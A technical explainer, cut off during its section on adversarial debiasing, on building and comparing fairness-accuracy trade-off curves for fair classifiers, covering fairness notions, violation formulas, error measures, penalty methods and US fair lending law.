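# Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off Curves for In-Processing Fair Classifiers: How to Build and Compare Them

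## What a fairness-accuracy trade-off curve shows

A fairness-accuracy trade-off curve shows how much accuracy a classifier loses as its treatment of different groups becomes more equal. One axis shows the model's prediction error, and the other measures how unequally the model treats the groups. Each trained model is one point on the graph. Many of these curves come from research on in-processing methods, which change how a model learns so that it treats groups more equally. These methods usually have a setting that controls how strongly they do this. Banks and regulators can also use the curves, because fair lending law raises the question of whether a lender could have had less disparity in its credit model for about the same performance.

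### One loan model, two groups

Binary classification sorts cases into two classes. *Achievable Fairness on Your Data With Utility Guarantees* (Taufiq, Ton and Liu, 2024) uses loan default as its example, and its notation is common. X is what the bank knows about an applicant, such as income and the size of the loan. Y is the label the bank wants to predict, in this case whether the applicant repays. A is the sensitive attribute, such as race or sex, used to compare how the classifier treats different groups. The bank trains a classifier h on past loans for which it knows Y, then approves a new applicant when h(X) = 1, meaning the model predicts repayment.

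Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for loans, and their features sort them into three bands. The repayment rate is 90% in the top band, 60% in the middle and 30% in the bottom, and these rates are the same for both sexes. From top to bottom, the bands contain 500, 300 and 200 men, and 200, 300 and 500 women. A model trained only for accuracy predicts repayment wherever it is more likely than not, so the bank approves the top and middle bands. It approves 80% of the men and 50% of the women, even though the model never received sex as an input. The model's predictions are wrong for 520 of the 2,000 applicants, or 26%, and no other rule based on the bands has a lower error.

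The disparity here comes from applying one cutoff to two different distributions. Ho and Xiang (2020) illustrate the same effect in *Affirmative Algorithms* with two histograms of credit scores. They also describe a second cause, in which a feature means different things in different groups. Their example is a technology company that predicts job performance partly from the number of elective computer science courses a candidate took. Minority students took fewer of these courses, in part because they felt alienated in the curriculum, and for them the count is a poor predictor of later performance. A single model fitted to everybody still weights the count heavily, so the company turns away strong minority candidates.

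Which group fares worse has to be determined from data. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025), an audit of a large online lender in the United States, found that the lender's risk model was miscalibrated by race and gender, meaning its predicted risks were systematically too high or too low for some groups. The errors appeared to favour Black borrowers and men.

### Where a method intervenes, and who needs the sensitive attribute

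Researchers usually sort methods for reducing unfairness by the stage at which they act. *BiMi Sheets* (Defrance, Bied and colleagues, 2025) uses this classification in its proposed documentation format for such methods. Pre-processing transforms the training data to remove discrimination before training starts. In-processing modifies the learning algorithm, for instance by adding a penalty for unequal treatment to the loss, the quantity that training minimises. Post-processing changes the trained model's outputs without changing the model itself. The usual example in lending is a separate approval cutoff for each group.

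Every family of methods needs the sensitive attribute at some stage. A pre-processing method needs it for the training records, and also for each new applicant if it rescales that applicant's features by group. An in-processing method needs it during training, because the penalty compares groups, but the finished model can often run without it. With group-specific cutoffs, the underlying model can train without the attribute, but the bank must know it to set the cutoffs and for every applicant it scores.

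These differences matter in lending. Ho and Xiang wrote in 2020 that group-specific cutoffs would violate the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the 1974 US law against discrimination in credit. In the lending audit, adding race and gender to the risk model would have corrected its miscalibration but broken fair lending law. Using the attribute only in training looks safer, but many lenders avoid that too. For *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), Black, Bogen and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and vendors in US consumer finance. Many described a firewall between the people who build models and the people who hold demographic data. One engineer recalled modellers who had to change a model without seeing the analysis that had shown its problems. Another lender gives its modellers an automatic estimate of bias but caps the number of runs, because with 150 iterations a modeller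 could begin to infer the demographic data. A cap like this could make it hard to draw a trade-off curve, which takes many such runs.

A model can apply different standards to different groups even if the attribute is withheld at prediction time. If other features correlate strongly enough with group membership, the model can in effect reconstruct it. *Fairness vs Performance* (Wilms and Heitz, 2026) gives an example in which an in-processing method arrived at different cutoffs for different groups without access to the attribute.

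### The curve and the achievable frontier

To plot anything, one needs a fairness violation, a number that measures how far a classifier departs from a stated notion of fairness and that equals zero when the classifier meets it exactly. The simplest is the gap in approval rates, which belongs to the notion called demographic parity:

Φ(h) = | P(h(X) = 1 given A = 1) − P(h(X) = 1 given A = 0) |

Other notions compare error rates instead, and the choice among them changes the curve. For the invented bank, five possible lending rules give these points:

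| Who gets a loan | Men approved | Women approved | Violation | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top and middle bands | 80% | 50% | 0.30 | 26% |
| Top and middle bands, except half of the middle-band men | 65% | 50% | 0.15 | 27.5% |
| Top and middle bands, except all middle-band men | 50% | 50% | 0 | 29% |
| Top and middle bands, plus half of the bottom band | 90% | 75% | 0.15 | 33% |
| Everyone | 100% | 100% | 0 | 40% |

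A method's trade-off curve is the set of fairness-accuracy points it reaches as its strength setting varies. Defrance and colleagues distinguish methods with a tunable strength from those that offer neither tuning nor a guarantee. A method of the second kind contributes a single point instead of a curve.

The achievable frontier is a different object, because it belongs to the data and to a stated class of classifiers, whatever method anyone uses. Taufiq and colleagues define it for a class H (all neural networks of a certain design, say) and an accuracy threshold ψ:

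τ(ψ) = the minimum of Φ(h) over all h in H, subject to acc(h) ≥ ψ

Φ and acc refer to the whole population from which the data come, so we can only estimate them from a finite sample. One can also trace the frontier in the other direction by finding the lowest error at each level of violation.

In the bank's case, if H contains every rule that may use both band and sex, the lowest achievable violation is 0.30 at a required accuracy of 74%, 0.15 at 72.5%, and zero at 71%. The 0.30 is the violation of the accuracy-only rule. If the rule can use only the band, turning middle-band applicants away no longer narrows the gap, because that band has as many men as women. The way to narrow it that loses the least accuracy is to lend to people in the bottom band, most of whom will default. Halving the violation then lowers accuracy to 67%, and removing it means approving everyone, which lowers accuracy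 to 60%. The applicants are the same in both cases, so the two frontiers differ only because the classes of rules differ. Anyone who reports a "best achievable" curve therefore has to state which inputs the classifiers could use.

The widest class contains every possible decision rule, including those that depend on the sensitive attribute. Wilms and Heitz show that the frontier of this class depends on the population, on what the decision-maker gains or loses from each outcome, and on the chosen fairness score. It does not depend on how the model is built, so pre-, in- and post-processing methods all face the same limit. A particular method may fall well short of it because its model type may be too restrictive, its training data are finite, and training usually minimises a smooth surrogate instead of the fairness violation itself.

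The frontier runs from the most accurate classifier to the fairest, and error never falls along it as the fairness violation shrinks. Tang, Cheng and colleagues (2023) prove in *A Theoretical Approach to Characterize the Accuracy-Fairness Trade-off Pareto Frontier* that, under some conditions, accuracy drops abruptly once a classifier is pushed far enough towards equal error rates. Measured curves do not always show a trade-off. In the experiments of *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026), fairness constraints typically reduced accuracy, but one of them raised it on Adult, a widely used dataset for predicting income from census records. If a constrained model is both fairer and more accurate than the model trained for accuracy alone, and the difference is more than noise, then the model trained for accuracy alone was not on the frontier.

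Neither the curve nor the frontier shows how a rule reached equality. The bank can equalise approvals with the least error by refusing 300 middle-band men, 60% of whom would have repaid, but no additional woman gets a loan. Approving 300 more women from the bottom band would also close the gap, but the error would be 32%. On these two axes, the first policy is better because it closes the gap with less error.

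### Which points can be ranked

One classifier dominates another when it is at least as good on both error and violation and strictly better on at least one; Tang and colleagues write this as a pair of inequalities. Refusing half of the middle-band men (violation 0.15, error 27.5%) dominates lending to half of the bottom band (0.15, 33%). Neither it nor the accuracy-only rule (0.30, 26%) dominates the other, because each is better on one axis. To choose between those two, the bank has to decide how much extra error it will accept for a smaller violation, which it cannot determine from the data. The frontier consists of the points that no achievable point dominates. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) applies the same definition to pairs of errors, one for each group.

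When papers report only one point per method, readers cannot tell how much of the difference between two results comes from the methods and how much comes from the violation level at which each team chose to stop. Suppose two research teams each publish a result on the bank's data. The first team's method ignores sex and has 28.8% error at a violation of 0.24. The second team's method uses sex and has 29% error at zero violation. Neither result dominates the other, and a reader who cares mostly about accuracy might pick the first. But the second method would have had 26.6% error at a violation of 0.24, and the first would have had 40% error at zero violation.

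*What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) gives a real example of a related confusion. Its comparison initially showed a large fall in accuracy for the worst-off subgroup. Much of that fall was not a real loss to the subgroup but came from comparing methods at different operating points (different balances between positive and negative predictions). Correcting for this made the drop smaller but did not change the ordering of the methods.

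### What people use the curves for

A lender choosing a model to deploy can set a limit on error and take the lowest violation available within it, which is the frontier formula with a value chosen for ψ. A few of the people Black and colleagues interviewed described roughly this process, in which their firms build thousands of candidate models and select the fairest one within 1–2% of the best performance. Most firms use a cruder method, retraining the model with one input removed at a time. Firms often tolerate almost no loss of performance. One participant described modellers whose baseline scored 0.5 on a measure of how well a model separates defaulters from other borrowers, and who would not accept an alternative at 0.49. A lender with zero tolerance has no use for the rest of the curve. Two participants thought this strictness was inconsistent, and one pointed out that firms may let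 a model's performance fall by 2.5% or 5% over time before they retrain it.

The curve also shows why a single fairness target may not suit every dataset. Taufiq and colleagues compare two imaginary crime datasets, one with equal crime rates across racial groups and one where historical factors have made the rates unequal. Keeping the fairness violation below 10% would reduce accuracy much more on the second, so they argue for setting the requirement after looking at the trade-off on the dataset being used.

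Researchers mainly use curves to compare methods. Curves are considerably better for this than single points, but each comparison holds only for one dataset and one fairness violation. Defrance and colleagues argue that no general leaderboard of these methods can exist, because what counts as bias depends so heavily on the setting.

Auditors also use the curve to check whether a less discriminatory model was available. US law distinguishes disparate treatment, which is deciding based on a protected characteristic, from disparate impact, where a neutral-looking practice produces unequal outcomes without adequate business justification. In a disparate-impact case, it matters whether the lender could have met its goal with less disparity. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that such an alternative exists in nearly all cases, since many different models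 can perform about equally well on the same task, and that firms should therefore make reasonable efforts to find one. An auditor who finds a model that dominates the deployed one has direct evidence of an alternative. A search that finds nothing is weaker evidence that no alternative exists, and its strength depends on which models the auditor searched. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025), which uses mortgage lending as its case, criticises searching within a single type of model and recommends comparing several types first.

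The legal basis for such audits in US credit is in dispute. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a rule stating that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not cover disparate impact. The rule took effect on July 21, according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* from the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group. Black and colleagues note that courts have consistently read the Act to cover disparate impact. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development corporations sued over the rule on October 29, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from NCLC, which is helping to represent the plaintiffs. Lenders still face disparate-impact liability under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws, and Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking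 Finalized* advises them not to abandon disparate-impact analysis.

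## Choosing the fairness violation and the error measure

Before searching for a less discriminatory credit model, an auditor needs to decide how to measure discrimination. This means choosing a fairness notion and a formula for its violation. Papers often name the notion but give the formula only in a footnote or in the code, even though changing the formula can double the measured violation for the same model.

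### Three notions

Demographic parity, the notion behind the invented bank's approval gap, requires equal selection rates (shares of positive predictions):

P(h(X) = 1 given A = a) is the same for every group a

*Common fairness metrics*, part of the user guide for the open-source Python library Fairlearn, lists other names for this notion, including independence, statistical parity, group fairness and disparate impact. The formula identifies the notion more reliably than any of these names.

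Equal opportunity looks only at people whose true label is positive. For a lender these are the applicants who would repay, and the notion requires the same true positive rate in every group:

P(h(X) = 1 given A = a, Y = 1) is the same for every group a

Equalized odds adds the same requirement for people whose true label is negative, so the false positive rates must match as well:

P(h(X) = 1 given A = a, Y = y) is the same for every group a, for y = 0 and for y = 1

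*A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) presents equalized odds as a remedy for two known flaws of demographic parity. First, a bank can satisfy demographic parity by assessing men carefully and approving half of them, then approving half of the women at random. Second, demographic parity rules out a perfect classifier whenever the groups differ in how often the true label is positive. Equalized odds has neither flaw, but it assumes the recorded labels are correct, which is a problem where they are biased. These fairness notions also conflict in most realistic data, so a model that satisfies one will usually violate another.

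Other notions compare precision (the share of positive predictions that are correct) or overall accuracy between groups. Not every training method can target every notion. The method of Agarwal and colleagues handles the three notions above but not equal precision, because precision is computed over the people the classifier selects, who change during training.

### One classifier, many violations

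In this example, a classifier is tested on 1,500 people. Group A has 1,000 members, of whom 500 are truly positive, and group B has 500 members, of whom 150 are truly positive. The true positive rate is 0.8 in group A and 0.6 in group B. The false positive rate is 0.2 in group A and 0.1 in group B.

| | Group A | Group B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positives | 400 | 90 | 490 |
| False negatives | 100 | 60 | 160 |
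| False positives | 100 | 35 | 135 |
| True negatives | 400 | 315 | 715 |
| Selected (true plus false positives) | 500 | 125 | 625 |
| Selection rate | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.417 |

All the violations below are in use, and all of them describe this one classifier.

| Violation | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity, gap between groups | 0.50 − 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Demographic parity, largest deviation from the overall rate | 0.417 − 0.25 | 0.167 |
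| Demographic parity, lowest rate over highest (here 1 is fair) | 0.25 / 0.50 | 0.5 |
| Demographic parity, largest relative deviation from the overall rate | 1 − 0.25 / 0.417 | 0.4 |
| Equal opportunity, gap between groups | 0.8 − 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Equalized odds, maximum of the two gaps | larger of 0.2 and 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Equalized odds, sum of the two gaps | 0.2 + 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Equalized odds, mean of the two gaps | (0.2 + 0.1) / 2 | 0.15 |

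Agarwal and colleagues plot the largest deviation from the overall rate. *ABCFair* (Defrance, Buyl and De Bie, 2024), a benchmark of ten fairness methods, divides each group's rate by the overall rate and reports the largest deviation from one. Many other papers plot the gap between groups. The classifier above would score 0.167, 0.4 and 0.25 on these three measures, respectively, so readers can't compare methods by overlaying curves from these papers.

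Some of these differences are harmless within a single study. With two groups, the largest deviation from the overall rate equals the gap multiplied by the larger group's share of the population, here 0.25 × 2/3. This multiplier is the same for every method tested on the same people, so switching formulas rescales the axis without changing the order of the methods. The multiplier varies between datasets. It is about 0.68 for gender in the Adult income data, where the larger group is roughly twice the size of the smaller, and 0.5 where the groups are equal in size.

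The choice of measure matters more for equalized odds, because the order of two methods can depend on how one combines the gaps. Suppose a second classifier has a gap of 0.18 in both the true and the false positive rate. It is fairer than the classifier in the table by the maximum gap (0.18 against 0.2) but less fair by the sum (0.36 against 0.3). Fairlearn lets the user choose between the worst of the two gaps and their mean, and separately between comparing the groups with each other and comparing each group with the overall rate. All four combinations are called "equalized odds difference", but their values for the classifier in the table range from 0.11 to 0.20.

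### Differences and ratios

The gap and the ratio diverge most when rates are low. Yeh, Metevier and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing the Relationship Between Difference and Ratio-Based Fairness Metrics*, give the case of a model that wrongly labels 2% of Black defendants and 1% of white defendants as likely to reoffend. The gap is 0.01, which looks negligible on a plot, yet Black defendants face twice the risk of a false label. If M₀ and M₁ are the two groups' rates, the two violations have a simple relation:

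1 − (smaller rate / larger rate) = |M₁ − M₀| / max(M₁, M₀)

Since the larger rate is at most one, the ratio violation on the left is never smaller than the gap, so limiting the ratio violation also limits the gap. But a small gap can occur with almost any ratio. Yeh and colleagues drew 1.5 million random logistic regression models for each setting and measured both violations on a recidivism dataset and a lie-detection dataset. For false positive and false negative rates, the pairs of values spread over a large area. For overall accuracy, they fell close to a straight line, which follows from the formula when the larger accuracy hardly varies between models.

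Yeh and colleagues conclude that researchers should prefer the ratio unless the application gives a reason for the difference. They also asked five teams of authors about their choice, and all five had used the difference simply because earlier papers had.

Their recommendation is sound for rare harms, but the ratio also has a weakness, because it changes when one counts the opposite outcome. In the worked example, the selection rates have a ratio of 0.5, while the rejection rates, 0.50 and 0.75, have a ratio of 0.67. The gap is 0.25 either way. The ratio also changes for equal opportunity, from 0.75 for the true positive rates to 0.5 for the false negative rates.

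The choice of which class to code as positive can greatly change the ratio of selection rates. In *FFB*, a benchmark of in-processing methods, Han, Chi and colleagues (2023) trained unmitigated models on KDDCensus, a large census dataset for predicting income, and coded the much larger class as positive. On average, the selection rates of the two sexes differed by 3.6 percentage points and their ratio was 96%, which looks close to equal. These averages imply rates of about 0.99 and 0.95. If they had counted predictions of the rarer class instead, the rates would have been about 0.01 and 0.05, with a ratio of roughly a quarter.

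Which of two models is worse can also depend on whether the measure is the gap or the ratio. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, the model that predicts whether annotators found a face attractive had a gap of 52 points between the sexes and a ratio of 30%. The model that predicts wavy hair had a smaller gap, 34 points, but a worse ratio, 17%.

US employment practice also uses a ratio. The general form is the p-rule, under which the lowest selection rate must be at least p% of the highest. The four-fifths rule, from the federal Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, sets p at 80, so the example classifier fails it at 50%. The rule's official standing is now weak. A Justice Department opinion of June 9, 2026 concluded that the Guidelines are unlawful and unconstitutional, and the federal personnel office, OPM, has since removed references to them from its regulations.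 According to the National Law Review, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal law against job discrimination, scheduled its own rescission for November 2026, effective January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal went to the White House for review. Even before this, passing a numerical test did not prove that conduct was lawful. *Group Fairness Metrics*, a page of Hilde Weerts's online course, gives this warning about such measures in general. Researchers can still draw a line at 0.8 as a familiar reference point, but they should not label it the legal limit.

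### More than two groups

With several groups, most formulas use only the largest disparity. The gap is the highest group rate minus the lowest, as in Fairlearn, and the deviation is the largest absolute difference between a group's rate and the overall rate.

Splitting a group can never lower such a violation. A group's rate is the weighted average of its subgroups' rates, so at least one subgroup's rate is as extreme as the group's, and usually more so. Suppose the highest group rate is 0.50 and group B has a selection rate of 0.25, made up of 400 people with a rate of 0.30 and 100 people with a rate of 0.05. Splitting B into these two subgroups raises the largest gap from 0.25 to 0.45 and lowers the ratio from 0.5 to 0.1, even though the classifier has not changed.

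Defrance and colleagues measured the size of this effect on a task that predicts public health coverage from US census data, defining the groups in three ways. The binary format compares an advantaged group with everyone else. The parallel format takes several attributes, such as sex and race, and reports the worst violation on any one of them. The intersectional format treats every combination as its own group, so that Black women are compared with white men. For the same unmitigated model, the demographic parity violation on scores was 0.046 in the binary format, 0.17 in the parallel format and 0.48 in the intersectional format, so readers need to know the format to judge whether a reported violation is good.

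A maximum has two further drawbacks for a trade-off curve. Improving the rate of a group that is not at the extreme does not change the violation, so a method can help most of the disadvantaged groups and show no progress on the plot. The extreme group is also often small, which makes its rate a noisy estimate. Averaging over groups would reduce both problems, but it could hide a severe disparity against a small group. A maximum is therefore usually the better main measure, provided the paper also reports the rates of all groups.

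### Hard predictions and scores

Most classifiers produce a score between 0 and 1, and a threshold turns it into a decision. One can measure demographic parity on the decisions (hard predictions) or on the scores. On the health-coverage task, the unmitigated model's binary violation was 0.11 on decisions and 0.046 on scores.

The simplest score measure is the gap between the groups' average scores. *Retiring ΔDP* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) shows how this measure can fail, using an example with eleven invented people. In one group, four people score 0.4 and one scores 0.9. In the other, all six score 0.5. Both averages are 0.5, so the gap is zero. But at a threshold of 0.5, the classifier selects one person in five from the first group and everyone from the second, a gap of 0.8 in selection rates.

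A gap in decisions has the opposite limitation, because it describes only one threshold. In another of their examples, one group scores 0.35 and 0.55 and the other scores 0.45 and 0.65. A threshold of 0.5 selects half of each group, so the gap is zero. Raising the threshold to 0.6 selects nobody from the first group and half of the second, so the gap is 0.5 (the paper prints 0.67, which is an error).

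Their proposed remedy is to compare the whole distributions. Let F₀(t) be the share of one group with a score of at most t, and F₁(t) the same share in the other group. The area between the two cumulative curves is

ABCC = ∫₀¹ | F₀(t) − F₁(t) | dt

At any threshold t, the difference between the curves is the gap in selection rates, so the area is the average of that gap over all thresholds from 0 to 1. The area is zero only when the two groups have identical score distributions, which is equivalent to demographic parity at every threshold. For the eleven invented people, the area is 0.16.

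Han and colleagues tested this on US employment data by training a neural network with a penalty on the gap between two groups' average scores. The gap fell close to zero, but the groups' score distributions remained visibly different. When they re-evaluated existing fair models with the new measures, they found a stronger trade-off between fairness and accuracy than earlier work had suggested, because part of those models' apparent success had come from matching averages.

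The area suits cases where the threshold will move, such as college admissions, where the number of places varies from year to year. It suits a fixed decision rule less well because it averages over thresholds that nobody will use. In the FFB results for COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants, the unmitigated model had a gap of 13.4 points in decisions between the sexes but an area of only 5.8 points. The area also depends on the scale of the scores. Moving every score halfway towards 0.5 halves the area without changing the ranking of people or any decision at a threshold of 0.5. A method can therefore look fairer on this measure just by making a model less confident, so a curve that uses it should come with a check on whether the scores are still accurate as probabilities.

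### The error axis

Agarwal and colleagues define error in the usual way, as the probability of a wrong prediction, P(h(X) ≠ Y). The example classifier makes 295 mistakes on 1,500 people, so its error is 19.7% and its accuracy 80.3%. Three alternatives are common.

- Balanced accuracy is the average of the true positive rate and the true negative rate over the whole population, here (490/650 + 715/850) / 2 = 0.80.
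- F1 combines precision with the true positive rate. It equals 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where the letters stand for the counts of true positives, false positives and false negatives, here 980/1,275 = 0.77.
- AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case has a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. It needs scores, so one cannot compute it from the counts.

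These measures agree fairly well when the classes are of similar size, as in the example, but diverge when one class dominates. The table gives results, in percent, for unmitigated models in Han and colleagues' benchmark. The balanced accuracies are approximate because they are calculated from the average accuracy, the average F1 and the class sizes.

| Dataset | Larger class | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | F1 | AUC | Parity gap |
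|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 75%, negative | 85.4 | 77 | 66.8 | 91.1 | 16.7 |
| Bank (who takes up a deposit offer) | 88%, negative | 91.2 | 71 | 54.3 | 94.1 | 10.9 |
| KDDCensus (income) | 94%, positive | 94.9 | 65 | 97.3 | 94.0 | 3.6 |
| ACS-M (mobility) | 77%, positive | 76.8 | 54 | 86.5 | 72.9 | 0.2 |

Accuracy is the error measure most distorted by class imbalance. On Bank, a rule that predicts "no" for every client is right 88% of the time, less than three points below the trained model. It also satisfies all three fairness notions perfectly, because it treats everyone alike. A trade-off curve that uses accuracy would therefore be almost flat from the trained model to this useless rule, and a method that stopped making positive predictions would appear to achieve fairness with very little loss of accuracy. The same rule has a balanced accuracy of only 50% and an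 F1 of zero.

The problem appears on ACS-M even without a fairness method. The model's accuracy is about the same as always predicting the larger class, and its balanced accuracy is barely above chance. Its parity gap is only 0.2 points because it gives nearly everyone a positive prediction. Han and colleagues advise against using this dataset to assess fairness because the bias is so small. The AUC of 73% suggests that the scores do separate the classes to some degree, and that a different threshold could produce useful decisions and a measurable gap.

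Balanced accuracy weights each class equally, so a model cannot score well by ignoring the smaller one. However, a model trained for plain accuracy on imbalanced data usually has the wrong threshold for balanced accuracy. A fairness method that shifts the threshold can then improve both balanced accuracy and the violation, even though adjusting the unmitigated model's threshold would have improved balanced accuracy just as much. Anyone who plots balanced accuracy should therefore tune the unmitigated model for it too.

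F1 depends on which class is labeled positive. Adult and KDDCensus are both used to predict who earns more than $50,000, but the benchmark labels the smaller class positive in Adult and the larger class positive in KDDCensus. This explains most of the gap between their F1 scores, 67% for Adult and 97% for KDDCensus. With the labels reversed, the scores would be about 91% for Adult and 43% for KDDCensus. F1 is a reasonable choice when the positive class is rare and the model's purpose is to find its members. In other cases, its sensitivity to labeling is a good reason to avoid it.

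AUC does not change with the class ratio as long as the scores within each class keep the same distribution. This makes it comparable across imbalanced datasets, but a high AUC is weak evidence that the decisions are good. The model for the Bank dataset ranks clients very well, with an AUC of 94%, but at its actual threshold it misses about half of those who take up the offer. AUC also penalises methods that output only decisions. If a classifier's only scores are 0 and 1, its AUC equals its balanced accuracy, because it does not rank the people it selects, or those it rejects, against each other. In the health-coverage experiments, Defrance and colleagues found that a method based on group-specific thresholds had an AUC of about 70%, against 81% for the unmitigated model. At the looser fairness limits, its decisions were as accurate as the unmitigated model's, at 78.8%, so its lower AUC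 is due far more to the form of its output than to the quality of the method.

For this reason, the two axes should refer to the same output. Defrance and colleagues pair accuracy with violations on decisions, and AUC with violations on scores. If AUC is plotted against the gap in decisions, a change of threshold can alter the gap without changing AUC, so the plot hides any loss of accuracy.

None of these measures weights mistakes by their consequences. A lender that loses far more on a default than it earns on a repaid loan would do better with a weighted error, in which each false positive counts for more than each false negative. The method of Agarwal and colleagues accepts any error that is an average over individuals, including weighted error and, with fixed class weights, balanced accuracy, but not F1 or AUC. Researchers who train for one error measure and plot another should say so.

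### A rule to apply before training

A team that computes a dozen violations after training can nearly always find one on which its method looks best, so it should write down its choice of measures first. *How Fair Are We?* (d'Aloisio, Di Sipio and colleagues, 2024) describes a workflow in which domain and legal experts define the bias of concern before a data scientist selects a metric and computes anything. The following order works for a trade-off curve.

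1. State the decision, which outcome counts as positive, and who is harmed by which mistake. If the concern is who gets the loan, use demographic parity. If it is refusing people who would have repaid, and the labels are trustworthy, use equal opportunity. If wrongful approvals matter as well, use equalized odds.
2. Decide whether people will act on decisions or on scores, and measure both axes on that output. For decisions, fix the rule that sets the threshold.
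3. List the groups, including any intersections, and set a minimum size for each.
4. Write out the violation formula in full. A sensible default is the largest gap between any two groups and, for equalized odds, the larger of the two gaps. Where the rates are low, say under 10%, add the ratio and name the outcome it counts.
5. Choose the error measure from the class sizes and the costs of mistakes. Use plain accuracy when the classes are similar in size and the mistakes similar in cost, and otherwise balanced accuracy or a weighted error. Put the rule that always predicts the larger class on the plot as a reference point.
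6. Name one violation and one error measure as primary, and use only these to select models. Report any others as secondary.
7. Publish the four counts (true and false positives, true and false negatives) for every group and every model on the curve. From these, a reader can recompute every measure on decisions in this section and put curves from different papers on the same axes, if the papers used the same data and groups. For measures on scores, publish the scores too.

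## How in-processing methods produce the points

Most in-processing methods return one model for each value of the strength setting, so a curve of 15 points takes at least 15 training runs. The families of methods differ in what the setting controls and in how closely the result follows it.

| Family | Strength setting | For a smaller violation | One run gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | Weight on a fairness term in the loss | Raise it | One model |
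| Adversarial | Weight on a second network's loss | Raise it, though results are erratic | One model |
| Constraint | Largest violation allowed in training | Lower it | One model, or a random mix of several |
| Multi-objective | Often none | Pick another model from the run | Many models |

All in-processing methods have to deal with the fact that a selection rate gives gradient descent no useful direction. Gradient descent, the usual way to train a model, changes the parameters in small steps, each in the direction that most reduces the loss. But a tiny change in the parameters usually moves nobody's score across the threshold, so no decision changes and the gradient of the selection rate is zero. Most methods therefore train on a smooth surrogate for the violation.

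### Penalties

A penalty method minimises

L(θ) + λ R(θ)

where θ stands for the model's parameters, L is the average prediction loss, R is the surrogate and λ is the weight. Setting λ to zero gives the unmitigated baseline.

Gap regularisation uses the simplest surrogate, which replaces each decision with the score behind it. If m₁ and m₀ are the average scores of the two groups, then

R = | m₁ − m₀ |

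For equal opportunity, the averages cover only people whose true label is positive. Equalized odds adds the same gap for people whose true label is negative.

The prejudice remover, which Kamishima and colleagues introduced in 2012, penalises the mutual information between the prediction and the sensitive attribute, meaning how much one learns about a person's group from the prediction:

R = Σₐ Σᵧ P(a) P(y given a) ln [ P(y given a) / P(y) ]

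Here P(a) is the share of people in group a, and P(y = 1 given a) is the group's average score mₐ. If the larger group makes up two thirds of the data and the average scores are 0.50 and 0.25, the mutual information is 0.030. With two classes, the mutual information depends on the scores only through the group averages, so it reaches zero exactly when the gap does. For small gaps, this penalty is roughly proportional to the square of the gap.

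The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) compares whole distributions of scores. It starts from a kernel, a function that measures how similar two scores are. A common choice is k(u, v) = exp(−(u − v)² / 2σ²), which equals 1 for identical scores and falls towards 0 as they move apart. For n people, K is the n × n table of similarities between scores, L is the same kind of table for the sensitive attribute, and H is the matrix that subtracts averages:

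R = (1/n²) trace(K H L H)

If the attribute takes the values 0 and 1 and L holds the products of those values, the formula simplifies to

R = (p₀p₁)² × ( k̄₁₁ + k̄₀₀ − 2k̄₁₀ )

where p₀ and p₁ are the group shares, k̄₁₁ and k̄₀₀ are the average similarities within each group, and k̄₁₀ is the average similarity between groups. With the kernel above, R is zero only when the two groups have identical score distributions. For the eleven invented people whose group averages were equal, gap regularisation and the prejudice remover would both give a penalty of zero, but with σ = 0.1 the HSIC is 0.044. The drawback is the amount of computation, since a training batch of 1,024 people has more than a million pairs.

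A penalty weight is hard to interpret without the penalty's formula. In the FFB benchmark, Han and colleagues varied the weight from 0.2 to 4 for gap regularisation and from 50 to 1,000 for HSIC. Part of this difference comes from the scales of the two penalties. With group shares of 2/3 and 1/3, the HSIC defined above cannot exceed 0.1, while the gap can reach 1.

For most methods in the benchmark, a larger weight produced a smaller violation. Text data was the exception. On a dataset of toxic online comments, adjusting the weight changed the ratio of selection rates but had no visible effect on the gap or on the area between the score distributions. Violations also fluctuated much more than accuracy during training, so a model's position on the plot depends partly on when training stops. Han and colleagues stopped each run once the learning rate, which sets the size of the steps, had decayed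 below 0.00001. A team that compares methods should use the same stopping rule for all of them.

An evenly spaced grid of weights need not give evenly spaced points. The invented bank shows an extreme case. If its rules may use both band and sex, its frontier is a straight line, error = 0.29 − 0.1Φ, for violations Φ between 0 and 0.30. Suppose the bank could penalise the violation itself. It would minimise

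0.29 − 0.1Φ + λΦ

The best choice is the accuracy-only rule, with Φ = 0.30, for any weight below 0.1, and a rule with Φ = 0 for any weight above it. Trying fifty weights would therefore produce only two distinct points, and the rule that halves the violation would appear only by chance, at a weight of exactly 0.1. If the penalty is on Φ² instead, the best choice has Φ = 0.05/λ for any weight λ above 1/6. A weight of 1/3 then gives a violation of 0.15 and a weight of 1 gives 0.05, but no finite weight gives zero.

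Real frontiers are rarely straight, but a related problem arises wherever a frontier bulges upwards, because minimising a weighted sum cannot reach a point above the straight line between two other achievable points. A team that finds a gap in its curve can first try intermediate weights and, if the gap remains, a method that constrains the violation directly.

### Adversarial debiasing

Adversarial debiasing trains a second network, the adversary, to predict the sensitive attribute from the classifier's output. If the adversary predicts no better than it would from the group shares alone, the output carries no information it can use. Some versions give the adversary an internal layer of the classifier instead of the final score. For equalized odds, the adversary also receives the true label, so it can use only group differences among people with the same label.

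The training problem is

min over θ, max over φ: L(θ) − λ L_adv(θ, φ)

where φ stands for the adversary's parameters and L_adv is the adversary's prediction loss. The adversary's parameters move to reduce L_adv, while the classifier's move to reduce its own loss and increase L_adv.

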